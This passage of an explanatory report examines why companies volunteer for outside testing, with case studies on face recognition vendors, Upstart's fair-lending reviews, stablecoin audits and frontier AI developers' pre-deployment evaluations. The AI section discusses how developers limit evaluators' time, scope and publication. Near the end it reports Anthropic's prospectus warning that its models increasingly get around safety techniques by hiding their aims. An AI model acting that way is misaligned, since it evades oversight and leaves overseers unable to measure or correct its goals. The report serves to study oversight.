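Amazon and Microsoft had similarly wide product ranges, but only Microsoft entered the test, so product range alone can't explain their choices. Face recognition brought in a tiny part of either company's revenue. This makes Amazon's absence hard to interpret, because it could have stayed out to protect its other businesses from a bad score or because the reward for a good score was small.

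The rule of thumb for voluntary tests shows why the two motives are hard to tell apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a giant has a 95% chance of passing, would lose 1 on the product if it failed, and would pay 0.5 to take part. If passing is worth 2 but failure would cost its other businesses 50, the expected gain is 1.9 and the expected loss plus the cost of taking part is about 3.1, so it refuses because it is afraid of failing. If failure would cost its other businesses nothing but passing is worth only 0.5, the figures are about 0.48 and 0.55, so it refuses because the test isn't worth the trouble.

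Dozens of companies that depended heavily on face recognition entered a public test that identified them by name. This shows that depending heavily on one product doesn't generally stop companies from being tested when the test can win them contracts and they can try again. Their participation is weaker evidence that specialists were more willing than diversified firms to be tested, because NIST has no record of the specialists that considered entering and decided against it.

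### The test since 2023

In 2023, NIST renamed its recognition tests the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and moved tests of other kinds of face analysis into a separate programme. The rules for taking part did not change, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification* reports that 255 developers had made 702 submissions to the one-to-one test by March 2023.

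Specialists still use the results to sell their products. Rank One Computing, now called ROC, advertised itself as the leading American developer (ROC, 2025), a claim that Ever AI and Clearview had each made in earlier years. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top performance in the one-to-many test in August 2026. New companies also continue to enter. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID and the Vietnamese firm FPT Telecom did so in March 2026. Diversified companies such as NEC remain active too. These announcements cover only some of the entrants, so they don't show whether Amazon, Apple or Google has since joined.

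Amazon has accepted a narrower outside test. In October 2023 iBeta (2023), an accredited private laboratory, tested Rekognition Face Liveness, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera, not a fake such as a mask or photograph. The laboratory made 750 attempts to fool it, 150 with each of five kinds of fake, and none succeeded. The test did not measure how accurately Rekognition matches faces. But iBeta used an ordinary phone connected to the service, which shows that outsiders can test an Amazon cloud service while it runs on Amazon's own computers.

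Some buyers want the NIST test specifically. In *AWS Rekognition NIST*, a thread on Amazon's customer forum, one user asked whether Amazon planned to enter Rekognition in the test, which many of their company's contracts required. The only reply pointed to a government authorisation based on a NIST security standard, which covers data protection rather than face-matching accuracy.

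## Financial technology: an online lender that sought review, and two stablecoin issuers

Upstart, an American online lender, asked a regulator to examine its only product because investors were reluctant to fund the company while its legal position was unclear. The product is a credit model, software that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan and sets the interest rate. It considers education and work history as well as the usual credit records. Banks use it to lend through Upstart's website or their own, and in 2021 they used it to make 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. All the banks shared one model, so a finding that it discriminated could have disrupted almost all of Upstart's business.

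### Asking for a no-action letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulators at the time also applied it to models that did not use an applicant's race. If a lender used a neutral-looking rule that led it to reject a much larger share of Black applicants than of others, it had to show that the rule met a legitimate business need. Even then, the rule could be illegal if a less discriminatory one would meet the same need. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and regulators had not settled how to test a machine-learning model for it.

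Upstart told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in its *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017) that this uncertainty had made it difficult to raise capital and had made the company wary of advertising more widely or adding products. Upstart didn't want to drop the unusual variables, which it saw as important to its competitive advantage. A large bank with the same doubts could have shelved the model and gone back to its usual way of lending.

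In a no-action letter, an agency's staff tell a company that they don't currently intend to act against it over a specified matter. The CFPB issued its first to Upstart in September 2017. CFPB (2017) limited the letter to three years, one law and one use of one model, and staff could withdraw it at any time for any reason. It did not bind courts or other agencies, and it was not a finding that the model was legal.

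In return, Upstart agreed to test the model regularly for discrimination and to tell the agency before using new variables. It also had to compare the model's decisions with those of a more traditional one and share the results. Because Upstart accepted testing partly to get legal protection, its case is weaker evidence that a single-product firm would volunteer for a test that offered only publicity.

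### What the tests found

The CFPB published some results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. It approved applicants with middling credit scores, between 620 and 660, about twice as often. In its renewal application, Upstart (2020) reported that the advantage had grown to 44% more approvals in 2019.

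Upstart ran these tests itself, and the CFPB did not repeat them. The traditional model was hypothetical, so the size of the improvement depends on how well that model represented ordinary lenders. Yet Upstart announced the results with the words "According to the CFPB". A customer could easily have taken the results for the regulator's own findings, which would have given Upstart some of the benefit of an independent test.

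The 2019 results also showed no racial disparities that called for further analysis, but that finding came from comparing the two models with each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traditional model approves 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. A new model that approves 27% more applicants from each group would approve about 38% and 25%. Both groups gain, but Black applicants are still only two-thirds as likely as white applicants to get a loan, so a test of whether the new model widens that relative gap would show no problem.

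### Why Upstart gave up the letter

The CFPB issued a second letter in November 2020, with stricter conditions. These included checking the model's accuracy for different groups and researching less discriminatory alternatives, according to FindKnowDo's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model*. Upstart went public the following month, when reassurance about its legal position was probably most useful.

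Upstart left the arrangement about 18 months later. On 13 April 2022, it told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of variables to the model. The CFPB wanted time to review them. In late May, Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term so that it would expire almost immediately, and the CFPB ended the letter on 8 June.

Upstart said it did this because it needed to keep its models up to date "during a period of significant economic change". When the economy shifts, a model trained on older loans can misjudge who will repay. A diversified bank can tolerate a late update to one of its models, but Upstart's delay affected nearly every loan its partners made. In the termination order, which Banking Dive quotes, the regulator accepted that a proper review would have prevented the company from making quick decisions about its model.

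The letter had also become less valuable. In May 2022 the CFPB announced that it would put less emphasis on arrangements with individual companies, which it said had "proved to be ineffective". By the rule of thumb for voluntary tests, Upstart now had less to gain from taking part, and taking part had become more burdensome. A bad result doesn't seem to have driven the company out, but the public documents don't rule out that it also wanted to keep the new variables from close inspection.

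### The fair-lending monitor

Upstart remained under some outside review in 2022 because a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, was still testing its model under a separate agreement. That review began with criticism from an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, which reported in February 2020 that Upstart's model led to higher charges for otherwise similar borrowers who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. Five Democratic senators then wrote to the company, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published concerns about its use of applicants' schools.

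The advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, took their complaints directly to Upstart. In December 2020 the three signed an agreement appointing Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The review was voluntary only in a limited sense, because although no law required Upstart to sign, refusing could have led to a lawsuit or more bad publicity.

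Upstart changed the model before testing began. It grouped colleges by graduates' income instead of by students' average entrance-exam scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students had, on average, the same graduate income as other colleges.

Relman Colfax first looked for variables that acted as stand-ins for race, sex, national origin or age. A postcode, for example, might predict repayment mainly because it reveals an applicant's race. The final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), reports no strong evidence of such variables. But the method examined variables one at a time, so it could have missed combinations of variables that the model formed internally and that acted as stand-ins.

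The monitor then compared approval rates between groups, using the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate for the protected group ÷ approval rate for the comparison group

If a model approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.8. Relman Colfax treated a ratio below 0.9 as large enough to matter if it was also statistically significant, and the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.9. Differences in interest rates did not cross the monitor's threshold for any group.

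The approval gap did not show that Upstart had broken the law, since Relman Colfax had not adjusted it for applicants' creditworthiness. The firm often finds gaps of this size in other lenders' models, but those lenders don't usually publish them. Newspaper readers therefore learned about Upstart's gap but not how it compared with rivals' gaps, and a lender that saw the coverage had a reason to decline a similar review. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge" in a reply reported by National Mortgage News.

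### How much accuracy to give up

Because of the gap, Relman Colfax searched for a model that would approve more Black applicants and still meet Upstart's business needs. It found a likely candidate, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended a general rule for choosing future models, but it and Upstart could not agree on the rule.

The disagreement was about how to judge a small loss of accuracy. Any measurement of a model's accuracy is uncertain because it depends partly on which borrowers are in the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Upstart's model scores 100, with a likely range of 96 to 104, and a fairer model scores 98. Relman Colfax would accept the fairer model because 98 falls within the existing model's likely range.

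Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly. Because both can be scored on the same borrowers, an unusual sample tends to affect them similarly, and the difference can be much more certain than either score. If the fairer model were worse by 2 points, give or take 1, Upstart would conclude that it really is less accurate and reject it.

Upstart has the better statistical argument about how to detect a difference in accuracy, but a real difference can be too small to matter. Relman Colfax pointed out that lenders often tolerate some decline in a model's performance before rebuilding it. Such a lender would find it hard to argue that an equal decline is unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce discrimination. The monitor warned that if a fairer model must always be exactly as accurate as the current one, companies will rarely adopt one and testing may become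 "window-dressing".

The monitor's estimates of what its fairer model would have cost were mixed. The model predicted defaults about as well as Upstart's existing one, but Upstart also predicts early repayment, which reduces the interest that investors collect. The fairer model was likely to benefit Upstart directly but also affect the banks and investors that supplied the money, who might then have supplied less.

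Upstart's dependence on one product seems to have mattered most here. The company argued that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, and that its funders were very sensitive to any loss of accuracy. A bank that lends its own deposits could more easily tolerate a slightly worse model. Relman Colfax accepted that a court might side with either party, so Upstart's refusal was not clearly unlawful.

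Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.9 threshold for starting a search for fairer models. It planned to use its newest search method only below 0.8, though, citing the operating cost. It also proposed a lending programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, which the two advocacy groups and the monitor declined to help design or endorse. The monitorship was planned to last two years but ended in March 2024, after more than three.

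The CFPB's review of Upstart could delay changes to the company's model, and Upstart left when the delay became a burden. Relman Colfax could embarrass Upstart in public, but it could not stop the company from updating the model or rejecting its advice. A company that depends on one fast-changing product may find it harder to accept a reviewer who can delay a release than one who can publish a bad result.

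### Tether and Circle

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer sells a token for a dollar and promises to buy it back at the same price. It invests the dollar, often in short-term government debt, and keeps the interest. If customers doubt that the reserves are there, they may all try to redeem their tokens at once, as in a bank run.

Tether issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, which had a market value of about $184 billion in spring 2026, according to DL News. Circle issues USDT's main rival, USDC. Tether has put some of its profits into other businesses, but both companies depend overwhelmingly on their tokens. Circle is so exposed to the stablecoin market that its shares fell 6% in a day in September 2025, a drop Fortune (2025) attributed to Tether's plan to launch a new token in the United States.

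Outside accountants can examine an issuer in two main ways. In an attestation, they check a particular statement by the company, such as that its reserves exceeded the tokens in circulation on 30 June. In a full audit, they examine a whole set of accounts, including debts, the year's transactions and financial controls, and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

An attestation about a single day can miss shortfalls on other days. An issuer with 100 tokens and only 90 dollars could borrow 10 dollars the day before the check and return them the day after. In 2021 New York's attorney general described something similar at Tether. The company had published a bank's confirmation of its reserves on 1 November 2018, and the next day it began moving money to Bitfinex, an affiliated cryptocurrency exchange. The transfers eventually reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

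Tether went without a full audit for years. It parted with the accounting firm Friedman in January 2018, before Friedman had completed one. In October 2021 the American commodities regulator fined Tether $41 million for falsely claiming that dollars and other ordinary currencies fully backed its tokens. The regulator found that Tether had held enough of these currencies on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month sample. Atlas21 reports that Tether was by then publishing attestations, which the Italian branch of the accounting firm BDO later produced.

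Tether may not have chosen to go without an audit. The company said it was eager to hire one of the four largest accounting firms but struggled to persuade any of them, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Tether Finally Completes Independent Audit of Reserves With KPMG*. These firms have thousands of other clients who rely on their names, so they may have feared that a scandal at Tether would damage their reputations. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Tether had refused an audit or had been unable to arrange one, as with the companies absent from the eye-scan studies.

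Whatever the cause, customers did little to punish Tether for it. USDT remained the largest stablecoin even after the fine. According to the unravelling argument, customers should have assumed the worst and left. But many of them were probably traders outside the United States who cared most about exchanging the token easily, and the attestations may have reassured others.

Circle accepted outside examination much earlier. It has published monthly reserve reports since it launched USDC in 2018, attested first by Grant Thornton and later by Deloitte. It released audited accounts in 2021 during a failed attempt to list on the stock market. It chose to try again and listed in June 2025, so it must now publish audited accounts every year for as long as it stays listed.

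Openness did not protect Circle from a run. In March 2023 it disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was stuck in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell below 88 cents before the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits and the price recovered. The reserves were real, but an accountant's confirmation that money is in a bank does little to protect an issuer if the bank fails. The episode also shows why an issuer might fear disclosure, since a temporary problem with 8% of the reserves set off a rush to sell.

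In January 2026 Tether launched USAT, a token designed to comply with new American rules, and in March it announced that it had hired one of the big four accounting firms for its first full audit (Tether, 2026). Fortune (2026) observed that the audit could give the company "a stamp of legitimacy". Tether had more to gain from certification because it was entering a market with stricter regulators and more cautious customers.

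KPMG completed the audit in August, according to Kharif (2026), *Crypto firm Tether says KPMG completes long-promised audit*. KPMG gave an unqualified opinion, meaning it found the accounts fair in all important respects. That is much stronger evidence than an attestation. But the opinion covered only the 2025 accounts of Tether's issuing company in El Salvador, according to The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements*. KPMG followed the American accounting profession's general standards, while the new US law requires licensed issuers to meet the standards for listed companies.

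| | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Main token | USDT | USDC |
| Regular checks on reserves | Quarterly attestations | Monthly attestations |
| Full audit | First one completed in August 2026 | Every year, as a listed company |
| Audited accounts public | Not released when the audit was announced | Yes |

At the time of the announcement, Tether had released neither the accounts nor KPMG's opinion letter. Customers knew that Tether had passed but could not read details such as how the accounts valued its riskier assets. The two companies had about the same product concentration throughout these years, so concentration can't explain why one published audited accounts at least five years before the other obtained an audit. Their target customers and fundraising plans are more likely reasons.

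### Who enters a regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new financial product on real customers for a limited time while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first in 2016. According to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 companies went on to run a test. Most were start-ups, but the banks HSBC and Lloyds also took part in the first round.

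Entering the British sandbox seems to help companies raise money. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2020) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable companies that had not entered, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The gains were larger for smaller and younger companies, which investors know least about.

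Stronger companies might be more likely both to enter a sandbox and to attract investors, which would make the sandbox's effect look larger than it is. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared companies that entered in earlier rounds with later entrants. The FCA had accepted both groups, so they were more alike than entrants and outsiders. The results were similar, but this comparison can't fully rule out that companies applied just when they were ready to raise money, as Upstart's request suggests some would.

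Cornelli and colleagues suggest that entry helps a young company by giving investors information about it and reducing its regulatory costs or uncertainty. Upstart hoped for the same benefits in 2017. Most entrants are small and focused on one product, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of concentration. It also doesn't show how many single-product firms considered applying but decided not to.

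The American version attracted far fewer companies. Banking Dive describes participation in the CFPB's no-action programme as sparse, and Upstart had been in it longest. The agency also ran a sandbox, through which it approved Payactiv's product, which gives workers early access to wages they have already earned. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2022), 96 organisations and individuals criticised that approval in October 2021 and urged the agency to regulate such products as loans. The CFPB ended the approval the following summer. Entering the sandbox had given Payactiv regulatory relief, but it had also made it easy for opponents of the whole industry to single the company out.

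## Frontier AI developers: who lets outsiders test their models

Frontier AI developers train models at or near the highest current level of general capability. Several of them let outsiders examine a new model before its release, which the industry calls pre-deployment testing. The US government also tests AI models by agreement with the companies that build them.

The testers include government bodies and private groups. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which runs the face recognition tests. Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute. METR, an American non-profit, measures, among other things, how long a task a model can complete without human help.

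### Who has agreed to government tests

MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with the American centre in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

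Developers often give the centre versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed. An ordinary model may refuse to explain how to make a dangerous virus, which hides whether it could do so. Without safeguards, testers can see what a criminal might get from the model after bypassing its refusals. The results are also more embarrassing for the developer, because they show the worst the model could do.

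On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Three weeks later Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal review, according to a New York Times report relayed in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials had been pressing the company by email. The headline *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) appears to quote Meta's reply, which suggests delay more than refusal, though a reluctant company might give the same answer.

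Stanciuc also doesn't name Amazon among the companies that agreed. Either the Times didn't count Amazon as a major developer, or Amazon had an unannounced agreement.

The table below adds safety grades from the AI Safety Index, published in December 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. They used public evidence and a questionnaire that companies could decline to answer. The grades therefore mostly reflect a company's policies and openness, and they predate the agreements of 2026.

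| Developer | Main source of income | US testing agreement announced by 24 June 2026 | Models anyone can download | Safety grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | August 2024 | None | C+ |
| OpenAI | AI models | August 2024 | Some | C+ |
| Google | Advertising | May 2026 | Some | C |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | May 2026 | Some | Not graded |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Satellite internet and rocket launches | May 2026 | Some older models | D |
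| Meta | Advertising | None, but it hoped to sign | Older models | D |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud computing | None known | Some | Not graded |
| Mistral (France) | AI models | None known | Many | Not graded |
| DeepSeek (China) | AI models | None known | Its main models | D |

The diversified companies rely on AI more than the income column suggests. Google also uses its models to write answers in its search engine, and Microsoft runs its models inside its office software, so a serious flaw could damage products that customers don't think of as AI.

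### The two most concentrated American developers signed first

Seven of the developers in the table are American. In August 2024 two of them signed, and they were the two that now depend most heavily on their models. If product range made no difference and any two of the seven were equally likely to go first, the chance of this would be

2/7 × 1/6 = 1/21 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. But xAI was a separate company at the time, and its main product was a chatbot. With xAI in the concentrated group, the chance that both early signers would come from that group is

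3/7 × 2/6 = 1/7 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%, which is not very surprising. So even this small pattern depends on how one classifies a single company.

The date a company signed an American agreement is also an imperfect measure of its openness. Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 in November 2025, six months before it signed its American agreement. In late 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had let the British and American institutes jointly test models before release. Google was therefore later than they were, but by less than the table suggests.

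Anthropic and OpenAI had more to lose from a damaging finding about their models than Google or Microsoft did, but they still let outsiders test them. This counts against the common-sense prediction that single-product companies avoid outside testing. It is harder to say that relying on one product made the two companies more willing, because they have several other things in common.

### Other reasons to accept a test

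OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a stated purpose of making AI safe or beneficial. OpenAI started as a non-profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board.

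A company with that purpose might invite outside testers whatever else it sold. The safety grades fit this explanation better than one based on product concentration. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that sell little besides AI models, both got a D. So did xAI, which by then also owned the social network X. Google, which has a far wider range of products, got a C.

Capability also matters, because a government worried about cyberattacks has the most reason to test the strongest models. That may explain why Mistral has no known testing agreement with the US government, but it can't explain why Google, whose models were also among the best in 2024, signed 21 months after Anthropic and OpenAI.

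Meta may have delayed partly because it felt in June 2026, when the emails from Washington arrived, that it had little worth submitting. *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced what Meta called its most capable models four months later, in October. But Meta had already published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* in April, so it evidently thought its models were advanced enough to need a public account of its own testing.

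Business customers can demand evidence that ordinary users of a chatbot never ask for. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, with one point for each yes-or-no indicator. In the December 2025 edition, IBM, a diversified company that sells AI to other businesses, scored 95. Writer and AI21 Labs, two specialists with mainly business customers, had the next-highest scores. xAI and Midjourney, a specialist in image generation, scored lowest, with 14 each. Specialists finished near both ends of the list, so the type of customer seems to matter more than the number of products. However, the index measures disclosure, and a company can disclose a lot without letting anyone check it.

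An American developer also has political reasons to cooperate. Stanciuc describes the federal reviews as voluntary "at least in name". Anthropic had already seen how a dispute with the government could hurt its business. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Fortune (2026) reports that by June the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The department said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

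A hostile government is more dangerous to a company that sells only AI than to a large advertising company, which could lose its federal AI contracts with little effect on its business. A testing agreement may be an easy way for the AI company to keep some of the government's goodwill. This can't explain why Anthropic signed in 2024, well before the dispute. At most, it helps explain why the company renegotiated the agreement instead of withdrawing.

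### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can no longer stop outsiders from testing it. In 2025 CAISI downloaded several DeepSeek models, ran them on its own computers and published a critical report. DeepSeek could not prevent this, whereas a vendor of medical AI can usually block a test.

DeepSeek's low safety grade is compatible with its openness to testing. It published little about its own safety work, but outsiders could examine its main products more freely than Anthropic's. The drawback is that outsiders can download a model only after its release, and by then nobody can recall the copies.

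Meta used to publish the weights of its leading models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would do so again when it launched Muse Wonder, and that the decision affects what it must file with European regulators. If Meta keeps the weights private, outsiders will depend more on its permission than they did for its earlier models.

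### Access on the developer's terms

NIST sets the same terms for every entrant in its face recognition tests. Private evaluators of frontier models usually have much less control. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say the developer largely decides what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and which results become public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that each developer tends to write its own contract with the evaluator and outsiders rarely see the terms.

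When a developer controls how long outsiders can test its model, the test is weaker, even if nobody interferes with the results. OpenAI gave METR access to its o3 model about three weeks before releasing it in April 2025. Evaluators may find a dangerous ability in that time, but if they don't, they can't tell whether it is absent or would have taken five weeks to find. Short deadlines therefore favour the developer by making a reassuring result more likely.

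A developer can also narrow the scope of outside testing. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by a test of one model, since harm can also come from weak security, poor decisions or a model that the company uses only internally. An evaluator who sees only the version intended for customers learns nothing about these risks. Results also go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use the evaluator examined, so a new version would need a new review.

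The third kind of control is over publication. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had agreed to this in exchange for confidential information, and a company can reasonably check that a report doesn't reveal its secrets. But readers can't tell whether a company cut something to protect a secret or to hide a fault.

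Even a veto that developers seldom use can mislead the public about how common serious faults are. For example, outside evaluators might test 20 models and find a serious fault in five. If developers let them publish all 15 clean reports but only two of the bad ones, about 12% of the published reports would describe a serious fault, although 25% of the tested models had one. Adda and colleagues suspected this kind of selective reporting in drug trials, but here the published reports carry the outside evaluators' names.

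Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a light check from a deep one.

| Level | What it involves | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited access and heavy reliance on what the company tells the auditor | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
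| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

On this scale, even the companies that had accepted the most testing by early 2026 had accepted only the lowest level. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that carry out such assessments, so they would benefit from more demand for this work. Their description of current practice is still credible because they have worked under the contracts.

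In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see a model during development and notice what the company chose not to test. Anthropic has also joined with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business.

Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun. They also worry that evaluators who work inside a company will come to see its problems as the company does. Their concern is reasonable, but an outsider with three weeks' access, though more independent, will probably find less than an embedded evaluator.

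The two concentrated developers again moved first. By the end of 2026, it was too early to say how much they had given up. An evaluator that can see everything but needs permission to publish has better access than METR had in 2025, but is no freer to report what it finds.

Government testers don't depend on developers for their income, but they may face other pressure. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check what a developer had agreed to when it joined.

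In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, by then apparently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. A company in open conflict with the White House, as Anthropic was, would have reason to worry about who sees its test results and how they use them, especially if it had no other product.

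### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk. Anthropic, which relies almost entirely on one family of models, filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and went public in November. It therefore had to explain publicly how those models might fail.

Sacra, a technology research firm, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. About $17 billion of the 2026 revenue came in the third quarter. If a bad test result led customers to cut their spending by a tenth for three months, Anthropic would lose roughly $1.7 billion at the third-quarter rate, with no other line of business to replace it.

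Anthropic could easily survive such a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, puts the company's cash at $131 billion. Anthropic depends on a single product about as much as a one-drug company does, but a one-drug company may have enough money for only one more trial, so a failure can put it out of business.

A lasting loss of trust would be more serious. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, six times its cash. It can meet those commitments only if customers keep buying or investors keep funding it. One poor evaluation is unlikely to drive them away, but a finding that its models are fundamentally unsafe might.

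Anthropic also depends on Claude for its own coding and research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model that behaved badly in that work could introduce flaws into Anthropic's systems or into the training of later models. One fault could then damage both the product and the work meant to find such faults.

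Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how closely they follow their intended goals "may decline as a result". This is a remarkable disclosure for a single-product company to make to prospective shareholders. It also strengthens the case for outside testing, since an evaluator who doesn't rely on Claude is less likely to miss the same problems Claude does.

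The prospectus also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Limited liability gives the owners of even a company this rich less reason to look for such dangers early than the public would want.

Readers disagreed about how candid the document is. Nolan calls its list of risks, which includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", perhaps the wildest that any company has published before going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down, because it mentions the threat to human survival only briefly and treats misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary business problem. They are using different standards, since the warnings are extraordinary for a normal company but milder than the public statements of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys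 humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that the filing barely covers risks to people other than investors. The law is partly responsible, because a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares. Harm to other people belongs in it mainly if it could hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

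Nobody tested Claude for the prospectus either. The prospectus cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents. Investors can sue over false statements, which gives Anthropic good reason to be careful, but that is different from having its models examined. The threat of a lawsuit also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. The prospectus has 94 pages of risks, which describe what could go wrong but not how likely any of it is.

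Compulsory disclosure reveals more about a concentrated company than a diversified one. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also publish accounts and lists of risks, but theirs cover advertising, shops and data centres as well as models. Nearly every figure in Anthropic's accounts describes the Claude business. Monk found that companies with one line of business were less likely to volunteer earnings forecasts, perhaps for this reason. Once Anthropic chose to list its shares, it could no longer keep such information from rivals.

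As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's plans, the company was willing to host embedded evaluators even if other developers didn't, but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. Upstart similarly stayed with a monitor that could criticise it in public but left its arrangement with a regulator that could delay its model. Delays hurt a company whose only product must keep up with its rivals'.

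### Small suppliers to local governments

Unlike Anthropic, most companies that sell AI to American cities build products such as a chatbot for residents' questions or a tool for comparing bids, often on top of someone else's model. In 2023 a group of state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which wrote a factsheet of 23 open-ended questions for these suppliers. The questions cover how a system works, what data it uses and how the company tested it.

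For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed factsheets and interviewed ten public officials and nine people from vendors. All nine worked for companies with 200 or fewer staff, and one was the only person in the business. Many of the factsheet answers lacked the detail about design, testing and oversight that an official would need to judge the product.

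Officials hoped to use the form to compare products and spot risks, but vendors tended to treat it as advertising or as a chore that carried little risk. Vendors were reluctant to write more because they feared lawsuits, faced pressure from competitors, were unsure how readers would interpret an honest answer, and had little to gain from being thorough.

The coalition's rules help explain this. A vendor generally has to submit a factsheet to join or to sell to member agencies, so completing one can bring in business. But the coalition mainly checks that every question has an answer, without judging whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. A vague factsheet therefore meets the requirement as well as a frank one, and it reveals less to rivals and lawyers, who can read the completed forms in the coalition's public register.

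Under the rule of thumb for voluntary tests, a vendor gains the same from certification whatever it reveals, while its possible loss grows with each admission. A sensible vendor will therefore fill in every box and say as little as it can. This would be true of a large company too, although a start-up may have fewer staff to write detailed answers and less money to survive a lawsuit.

The study can't show whether single-product vendors disclose less than diversified ones, because it includes no large companies for comparison. It also recruited vendors through the coalition, which probably attracts companies more willing than average to answer questions. Vendors that never joined may disclose even less, or may not sell to cities.

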